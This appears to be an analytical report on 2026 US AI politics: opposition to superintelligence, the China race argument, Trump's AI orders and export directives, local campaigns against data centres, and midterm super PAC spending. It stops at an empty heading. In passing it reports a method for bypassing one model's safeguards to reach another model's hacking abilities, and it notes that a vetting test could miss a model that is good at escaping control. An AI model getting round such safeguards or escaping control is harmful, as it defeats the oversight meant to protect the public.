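Whether opponents of superintelligence can accept conditions for building it depends on why they oppose it. Those who consider building it blasphemy can accept only a permanent ban, like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, because no test could make it acceptable. They would object to the Statement on Superintelligence, which allows development once scientists and the public agree. Those who object to the risk can accept a safety threshold and negotiate over where to set it.

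Most voters seem to be closer to the second position. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, many respondents who preferred a ban to no regulation switched to mandatory standards when offered them. People who considered superintelligence an abomination would presumably have stayed with the ban. The survey is an imperfect test, though, because it offered weaker protection rather than a reward for giving protection up. A better test would offer opponents of superintelligence a yearly payment from its profits and measure whether the offer made them angrier. Miller's contempt for the idea that AI companies would fund a universal income suggests that it would make some of them angrier.

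Refusing to compromise can help a movement whose demands weaken as more people join. Supporters who consider superintelligence evil are less likely to stop campaigning when Congress offers parental controls. Moral disgust can also restrain a technology, as when scientists around the world condemned the Chinese researcher He Jiankui for editing the genes of babies in 2018. But AI companies have far more money at stake in more powerful systems than companies had in gene-edited babies.

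Stigma could also silence people the movement needs. Some of its most effective recent advocates came from AI companies, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, and the OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the Sanders bill. Engineers with similar doubts may find it harder to speak up alongside people who call them traitors.

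## The rivalry with China as an argument for speed and for caution

People who consider superintelligence a false god would object to it no matter who built it, but a more common worry in Washington is that China will build it first. Industry groups and the White House conclude that the United States can't risk regulating AI. Some safety advocates conclude that the country should keep advanced chips from China, guard its laboratories against spies and have the government test powerful models. Citing the rivalry has helped those advocates win policies, but it makes a halt to AI development harder to defend.

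### The case for speed

The argument for speed is that rules slow the companies that obey them, and Chinese companies don't have to obey American rules, so each American rule shortens America's lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg used this argument in 2018, when senators questioned him about a scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

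In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site carried the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on President Trump's 2025 AI plan, and cited the rivalry as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC, also says it opposes policies that help China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

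Few politicians in either party dispute that the United States is competing with China on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who both spoke at a 2025 AI hearing about beating China.

The argument's weakness is that it ignores how much delay a rule causes, so it applies equally to every rule. Suppose a company plans to release new models in January, July and the following January, and the government wants 90 days to examine each one. The releases move to April, October and the following April. Customers get each model three months later, but the delay doesn't grow as long as the company develops its next model while officials examine the last.

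The delay from a 90-day review would grow if the examiners fell behind. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accept a 90-day delay but doubt that the government has enough staff to carry out the review, noting that companies recently released six models in three months. Such a shortage would be as good a reason to hire more examiners as to abandon the review.

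### What the case for chip controls concedes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same rivalry to argue for a different policy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As Transformer summarises it, he wanted allied countries to develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to the necessary chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share AI's economic benefits, or face a superior, AI-equipped military.

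Biden administration officials held similar views. They had begun restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. After its release, several came to believe that AI as capable as people was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage.

Some of this thinking came from the AI safety movement. Jason Matheny, who worked on the controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford, and Open Philanthropy funded two of the think tanks that shaped the policy. Transformer, which reports these links, has little reason to exaggerate them because the same foundation funds it. Paul Triolo, a China analyst, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 concern about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into concern about China in particular.

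The same reasoning supports laboratory security, because a lead is worth little if spies can copy the model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The reasoning also supports government testing, if officials look for abilities that an enemy could use.

Someone who argues this way has conceded that the most important question is who controls superintelligence, which makes an American halt look like surrender. MIRI argues that nobody could control it, in which case an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one.

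The best defence of chip controls is that they can lengthen America's lead over China, giving American companies time to make their systems safe without falling behind. Suppose a system needs nine extra months of safety work. If the companies are 12 months ahead, they can do that work and still finish three months before China, but if they are only six months ahead, they will finish three months after it.

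But American companies are also competing with each other. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between the superpowers and one between about five companies. A company that is a year ahead of China but two weeks ahead of its nearest American rival can't spend nine months on safety unless its American rivals do the same. It needs a rule that binds them too, which advocates of speed oppose. Without such a rule, chip controls slow China but don't stop American companies from racing each other.

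### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Both arguments assume that China is trying to get there first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's article draws on a paper he wrote with the article's author and two others. They point out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

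Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, so the paper's stronger evidence is that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power in one place. A state effort on the American model would need to do this, and it would be difficult to hide. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of several whose leaders say they want AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

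One reply is that China lacks chips rather than ambition. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek as saying that its problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. If so, Chinese spending is low partly because the bans work, and China might race if the United States lifted them. Either way, the two countries do compete over sales, chips and military uses. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes only the narrower claim that their governments are racing for a single, decisive prize.

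Belief in that narrower claim could make it true. As in Grace's model of the arms race, if Americans wrongly believe that China is racing, they have a reason to race, and the Chinese then have one too. A Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in 2025 complained that Trump's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

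Chip controls can have a similar effect. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. An agreement to stop would need China's cooperation, so each round of controls may gain time but make an agreement harder. Washington could also trade the controls away in negotiations, but only if it were prepared to lift them.

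Rendall and colleagues oppose racing even if China races, for three reasons. The United States might lose. Fear of losing might start a war, or lead governments to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. And companies in a hurry might neglect safety and build something neither country could control.

They add that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival to stop it from being built. This is awkward for people who warn of extinction, because a president they convince has more reason to agree to a halt but also more reason to bomb the data centres of a country that refuses.

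### What the public thinks about racing

Americans seem to want both AI safety and a lead over other countries. In Gallup's 2025 poll, about four in five preferred safety rules to speed, and about as many wanted to stay ahead of other countries. If Gallup asked everyone both questions, at least 59% gave both answers. They may see no conflict, or may think the lead is big enough to allow some rules. Most people in the Politico poll said they would stop building an AI that showed signs of danger, but that question was about competition with rival labs, and people might trust a rival country less.

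The best evidence on international rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people online in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each proposal promoted either safety or innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could estimate how much each mattered.

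People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals (about 56% to 44%). This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The preference for international rules was about a quarter as strong.

The preference for international rules was also missing in the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules. Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation. In China the difference was smaller and not statistically significant in the main analysis.

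More than four in ten American respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding everyone who failed barely changed the overall results. A bigger limitation is that no proposal mentioned China, a treaty or losing a race. Someone who chose safety over "technological innovation" might choose differently after hearing that Beijing would ignore the rules. Rivalry may not always have this effect, since people across the seven countries favoured international rules most strongly for warfare, where a rival's advantage would be most dangerous. On this evidence, an American president could negotiate with China without defying public opinion, but there is little public demand for it.

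### The order Trump postponed and then signed

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model forced the White House to choose between its two versions of the China argument. Mythos was so good at hacking that Anthropic had limited its release. Officials drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily give the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before releasing them. Trump was to sign it on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington.

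Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had all called him. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary checks would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could make them compulsory. But Semafor and Kahn both report that OpenAI supported the executive order, and Kahn says Anthropic did too, so only part of the industry lobbied against it.

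Other explanations have less to do with China. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that several chief executives couldn't attend the signing. These explanations are compatible with the one about China, since a president who dislikes regulation may welcome a patriotic reason to avoid it.

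Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a very similar order. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable changes from the May draft: the Commerce Department would be consulted, and the government would have up to 30 days to review a model instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The lobbying thus delayed the order and shortened the review.

Security worries best explain why the order survived. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) traces the push for vetting to growing concern among banks and other institutions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports this explanation because it is mostly about defending computer networks. The National Security Agency decides which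 models count as advanced by testing their hacking ability, so the order could miss a model that was good at escaping control but mediocre at hacking.

Evidence that public pressure influenced the order is harder to find. Humans First sent a letter in May asking for mandatory testing, but the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing". Trump's advisers may still have noticed the letter, or polls showing that Republican voters wanted testing. No available account explains what changed Trump's mind between May 21 and June 2.

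### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The administration acted far more forcefully on June 12, when a letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

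According to Anthropic, officials said they acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which were meant to stop users from reaching Mythos's hacking abilities. The company replied that the method worked in only one specific instance and drew similar abilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which officials had not restricted. Some observers suspected a grudge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

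Rivalry with China does not explain the directive well, because the directive also shut out Britons and other allies. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "cartoonish" coming from a government that wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could hand Chinese companies a victory. The same objection had delayed the June order.

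Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved organisations at the government's request. This weakens the theory that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic, though a grudge could still explain why Anthropic was treated more harshly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the directive. Officials lifted the restrictions within three weeks, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish what persuaded them. The government's stated reason for the directive was security, and nothing in the record links it to public pressure.

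Sacks had predicted licensing by stealth, and within a month people on both the right and the left could say it had arrived. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) blames the June order, but the Commerce Department used export control powers it would have had without the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that abandoning the order would leave the government acting case by case, with no stable rules, but the government acted that way even with the order in place.

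The public couldn't easily judge the voluntary framework. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that officials finished it in early August and declined to release it. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

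### The September accord and the talks with Xi

Trump kept talking about winning, writing in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On September 29 he and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", though Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the legal definition did not change. Because of the new name, a voter could mistake a call to ban superintelligence in the older sense for a demand to ban ChatGPT. Whether Trump intended this is unknown.

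The accord's first deadlines are close. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

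Public pressure could have contributed more to the accord than to the June order. The accord came two weeks after the Pro-Human Assembly and five weeks before the midterm elections. But it also followed the hacking incidents and a call to slow down from the companies' own leaders, and companies usually prefer promises to laws. These explanations all fit the timing, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

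Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping fit the rhetoric of a race least well. After a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

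An agreement on military decisions would address one of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, but would not limit how powerful either country's AI becomes. The administration was also tightening its chip controls in the same month that it was negotiating with China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, from November 19, it required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had used such data centres to gain access to American chips abroad. Sanders had asked for the talks and Bannon for the restrictions, but neither got a ban on superintelligence.

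## Economic grievance and the campaigns against data centres

Many Americans can help decide whether a company builds a data centre in their town, but few can influence export controls or talks with Xi Jinping. Opposition to these buildings, which house the computers that train and run AI, has become the largest popular mobilisation around AI in the United States. Campaigners have stopped projects worth tens of billions of dollars and won nearly every local vote in 2026. But most opponents give reasons such as water, electricity and noise, and their victories probably do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

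### Why people organised against buildings

A data centre is large and visible, a council can refuse permission for it, and its opponents don't have to share the same reasons. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May 2026 and based on interviews in March, found that 71% of adults opposed having one built nearby, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed having a nuclear power plant nearby.

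In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres to explain in their own words why they opposed them. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%. About a fifth were worried about traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share about costs such as higher bills. No single complaint dominated, but a vote against a project would satisfy all of these opponents.

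The complaint that data centres raise electricity bills is well founded in some places but exaggerated in many others. It depends on who pays for new power lines and substations. If a utility spends $100 million on equipment for a data centre and recovers the money from 500,000 households, each household pays $200, unless regulators make the developer pay instead. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis which found that wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in neighbourhoods with data centres. In most of the country, though, storm damage and utilities' other spending have probably raised bills more.

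Some opponents are also angry about who gets rich. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), public policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy says that blocking the data centres behind technology billionaires' wealth gives people a tangible way to fight back. Jasmine Sun similarly argues in *AI populism's warning shots* that most people know nobody at an AI company and have no say in what it develops, so they "grasp at whatever leverage they can get".

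### How much they have stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

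The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months, according to Fortune (2026), but growth nearly stopped in the second quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for that quarter as 843 groups in 49 states and 45 disrupted projects worth $68 billion.

These totals include delayed projects, which may still go ahead, so they overstate what opponents have prevented. The research firm Relae counts only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 in the third quarter, worth an estimated $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Because the two trackers count differently, Relae's lower count is not evidence that opposition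 weakened after June.

### From petition to decision in Wilmington, Ohio

Wilmington shows how few people a local campaign needs. The city rezoned four pieces of land from rural residential to light industrial for a proposed $6 billion data centre. A group called Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development wanted a referendum to overturn the decision. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the group needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the number who voted in the last election for governor.

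The group handed in 1,529 signatures on March 20, enough for the referendum to go ahead even if officials had rejected a quarter of them. The rezoning went on the November ballot as four separate measures, and voters rejected all four. A developer who wants to build on that land now has to persuade voters who have just rejected the rezoning. By comparison, campaigners for an Ohio-wide ban on large data centres needed 413,487 signatures.

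Local petitions can also fail before anyone votes. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners objected to, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

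Officials who approve projects have faced threats as well as petitions. In April, somebody shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had recently approved a data centre in his district. *AI populism's warning shots* describes him telling a planning meeting that the project would create 300 jobs over three years, while the audience booed. The attack is weak evidence about opponents in general, who have had considerable success with petitions and votes.

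### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, voters decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured limiting development in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) gives the full count in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban | 12 | Passed |
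| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Permission for a particular site or project | 6 | Failed |
| Review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Nine of the 40 victories have no legal force, and four are the Wilmington measures, which concerned one project. Some of the binding ones are milder than a ban. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre on the site of an old General Motors factory (Ballotpedia, 2026). Any project on that site costing more than $450 million now needs voters' approval.

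News organisations gave different totals, mostly because they counted different things. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Semafor reported more than 30 localities in nine states. Both totals are consistent with Ballotpedia's, since one locality could have several measures and the tenth state was North Dakota, where the limit failed. Mansoor's figure of "close to 40" restrictions passed adds the 27 limits voters approved to the 13 pro-development measures they rejected.

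Some accounts were less accurate. The libertarian magazine Reason wrote the day after the election that opponents had won all but two contests, but Ballotpedia's later count is more reliable. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) attributes 46 victories out of 47 to the midterms, although six of those votes took place earlier in the year. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) says that all but one of the 41 measures halted, paused or banned data centres, but only 20 were bans or moratoriums. Bloomberg's headline said one town had voted in favour of data centres, but the town, Harwood, had only rejected a review requirement.

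Even the correct count probably overstates national opposition, because campaigners are more likely to collect enough signatures for a vote where a project is already unpopular. But this alone does not explain 40 victories in 41 contests, especially as national polls also find far more opponents than supporters.

### Whether opponents object to AI itself

In June, a study by Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises AI companies, seemed to show that people oppose data centres because they dislike AI. The firm surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home, and concludes that opposition to the buildings expresses broader anger about AI.

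Bove cites a Pew Research Center estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, so many of the 92% who don't know of one nearby probably do live near one. Pew also found that distance from a data centre has little effect on people's opinions of them. Milltown Partners is therefore probably right that the backlash extends far beyond people who live near one, but the 8% figure is weak evidence for this because it counts only people who know of a data centre nearby.

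The study is weaker still as evidence that most opponents distrust AI. In the results Bove reports, 67% of voters cited rising energy bills and 59% said that companies would keep the gains from AI. Someone can believe both and still trust the technology. The strongest claim in Bove's article, "What they oppose is AI", comes from Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, not from the survey. Vila thinks some people far from any project now see stopping data centres as the way to stop AI. A petition against one project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, many presumably from people who live elsewhere. That fits his description, but the number of signatures doesn't show why people signed.

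Milltown Partners also found much less opposition than other pollsters, with 34% opposing a data centre near their home and 38% supporting one. A middle option explains part of the gap with Gallup. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, which let people say they neither supported nor opposed a local data centre, 49% were opposed. That is lower than the 71% Gallup found at about the same time, but higher than Milltown Partners' 34%.

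The best evidence on whether opposition to data centres is opposition to AI comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed about the same (42%, then 39%). If people had turned against data centres because they were turning against AI, both figures should have risen.

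Frequent users of AI were also nearly as opposed to data centres as everyone else:

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to be bad for the country | Oppose a local data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Many times or almost daily | 29% | 60% |

Frequent users of AI are much more hopeful about it than other people, yet most of them still don't want a data centre built. This is an imperfect test of whether dislike of AI explains the opposition, because use is only a rough guide to attitude. A steady dislike of AI could also produce rising opposition to data centres once campaigners give people something to vote against.

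Trump's supporters show the same combination of views. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports an October CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, while 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home. So at least a quarter of them wanted AI development to continue but would not support a data centre nearby.

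In Gallup's survey, concerns about AI itself came mostly from the small share of opponents who had not mentioned resources, pollution, local life or money. The survey may slightly understate these concerns. Gallup asked about a building in the respondent's own area, which brings local problems to mind, and campaigners have learned to talk about water and noise because planning boards can consider them. But worry about superintelligence would have to be heavily underreported to be the main reason for opposition.

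### Sanders's case and what unions want

Senator Bernie Sanders is trying to connect these local complaints to the danger of losing control of AI. On March 25, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress protects the public from AI. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". The June version would also stop companies from expanding existing data centres, and the moratorium would last until Congress dealt with AI's economic, environmental and safety effects (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

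Sen. Bernie Sanders objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. He argues that the companies that expect to profit from replacing workers are also spending heavily on politics and building systems they may be unable to control. NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reports that he also called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race" at the bill's launch.

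Worries about jobs, wealth and extinction can all be blamed on AI companies, but they call for different remedies. Sanders and Trump have both supported some form of public fund that would share AI's profits with all Americans. Such a fund would help with inequality, but it would do nothing for people who fear extinction, and it would give every citizen a financial reason to want AI companies to grow. Sun suspects that politicians will use AI to justify policies they already wanted, and gives Sanders's support for a billionaire tax as an example.

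Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing AI development. Both said they would favour slowing down if other countries did too, which an American moratorium alone would not achieve. Sanders has also asked for a treaty with China, but his moratorium bill does not depend on one.

Sanders is also willing to accept serious economic harm. *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an interview in which he was asked about the claim that stopping all AI data centres would cause an immediate recession. Sanders answered that companies should have thought of that before investing so much in a technology they say could be dangerous. "Reap what you sow," he added. But a recession would put many of the workers he wants to protect out of a job.

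Sun noticed in late March that unions, like every other established interest group in Washington, were hurrying to produce plans for AI. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute wants measures such as stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, which are far more modest than the superintelligence ban that the teachers' and actors' unions endorsed in the Pro-Human Declaration. A union that bargains over how an employer uses AI assumes that somebody will go on developing it. Construction unions also have an obvious reason to want data centres built, which is the jobs that 55% of supporters of a local data centre mentioned in Gallup's survey.

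In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and repeated his call for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Giella quotes him calling the local votes against data centres "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The votes showed clear opposition to data centres, but voters in Wilmington had not been asked about superintelligence.

### Whether local bans reduce catastrophic risk

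Campaigns against data centres could slow AI development, because companies need enormous computing power to train more capable models, and computers need buildings and electricity. If towns refuse the buildings, researchers and governments have longer to prepare. Data Center Watch's figures suggest that the effect could be noticeable, since the projects disrupted in the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments it began tracking in that period.

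Nobody appears to have measured how much computing power the opposition has prevented. The projects blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 were worth about $198 billion, while the largest technology companies planned to invest $725 billion this year, mostly in data centres. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a project's cost is spread over several years and many delayed projects will go ahead. Still, they suggest that opponents have hindered the expansion without coming close to stopping it.

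Even a large reduction in computing power might not delay AI companies by much. Suppose the computing power available to them doubles every year, and local bans keep it a fifth lower than it would otherwise be. The companies then reach any given level about four months late. If they build half of the missing capacity elsewhere, the delay is less than two months. To delay them by years, opponents would have to block a growing share of new capacity each year.

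A shortage of computing power might not slow the most dangerous work. Data centres also run AI for ordinary customers, so a company facing a shortage could limit what customers use and keep training its next model. It could also look harder for methods that need less computing power, and a town that turns away a data centre has no influence over either choice.

The most common objection to bans is that they only move construction elsewhere. Sun's friends in the industry say that companies will build in other countries, or even in space, and she thinks they are probably right. A company would first try another American town, which would delay construction but barely change the total amount built. If companies moved abroad, a halt could become harder to enforce, because the computers might be in countries that had not agreed to it. American export controls limit where companies can send advanced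 chips, but they don't stop construction in friendly countries.

Developers find it harder to relocate data centres as restrictions spread. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes states and towns adopting rules before any developer has proposed a project. A company that could once have gone to the next county may have to look several states away, wait for a new connection to the power grid and then face another campaign. The objection that bans only move data centres is therefore weaker against a national movement than against a single town.

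Companies can also remove many of the reasons for opposition without making AI any safer. OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to cover the energy costs of their data centres, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google have announced ways to use less water. Residents would benefit if the companies kept these promises, but the data centres would be just as useful for building superintelligence.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would halt data centre construction until Congress passed certain laws, including one requiring the government to review AI products for risks to humanity before release. Companies that wanted to build again would then have a reason to stop lobbying against safety rules. A town council, by contrast, can bargain only over its own land, and is much more likely to ask for lower utility bills than for limits on which AI models can be trained there.

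## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new Congress, which has the power to regulate AI models. Super PACs on both sides of the AI debate had spent more than $70 million on the candidates. Few voters called AI their main concern, and Democrats won so widely that it is hard to show AI decided any race. Ads about AI mostly blamed technology companies for high bills and corruption, and warnings about extinction seem to have been rare.

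### The three camps and their money

Leading the Future is the largest super PAC in the pro-industry camp, which wants light regulation. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists contributions of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna. The super PAC's network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

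Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, write that it later reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and an aide to the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, says Leading the Future amassed $140 million. In her newsletter Citation Needed, Molly White used election filings to count only $75.8 million raised by the network's three main committees by July. The rest may be unpaid pledges, or money held by the network's affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

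Anthropic funds a rival network, Public First, which represents the AI safety camp. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes the network's central organisation, Public First Action, as a non-profit tied to three super PACs. One, Jobs and Democracy, supports Democrats, and another, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans.

Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Election filings can't confirm that figure because they show what a non-profit gives to super PACs but not everything it raises. CNBC (2026) also relied on the groups' own totals when it reported in July that the two networks had raised more than $200 million.

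The populist camp consists mainly of two newer and much smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups concentrate on attacking candidates they oppose. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the group was targeting both Democrats and Republicans. By mid-October, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million.

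Gage puts total spending at $72.3 million by November 6, with $27.9 million from the pro-industry camp and $44.4 million from the two camps that supported stricter rules. On those figures, supporters of stricter rules outspent the industry side by about 1.6 to 1, so the industry's losses were not victories by ordinary people over a richer opponent.

White's tracker gives a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals will probably change again because the committees had to report their final election spending by December 3.

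### How the candidates fared

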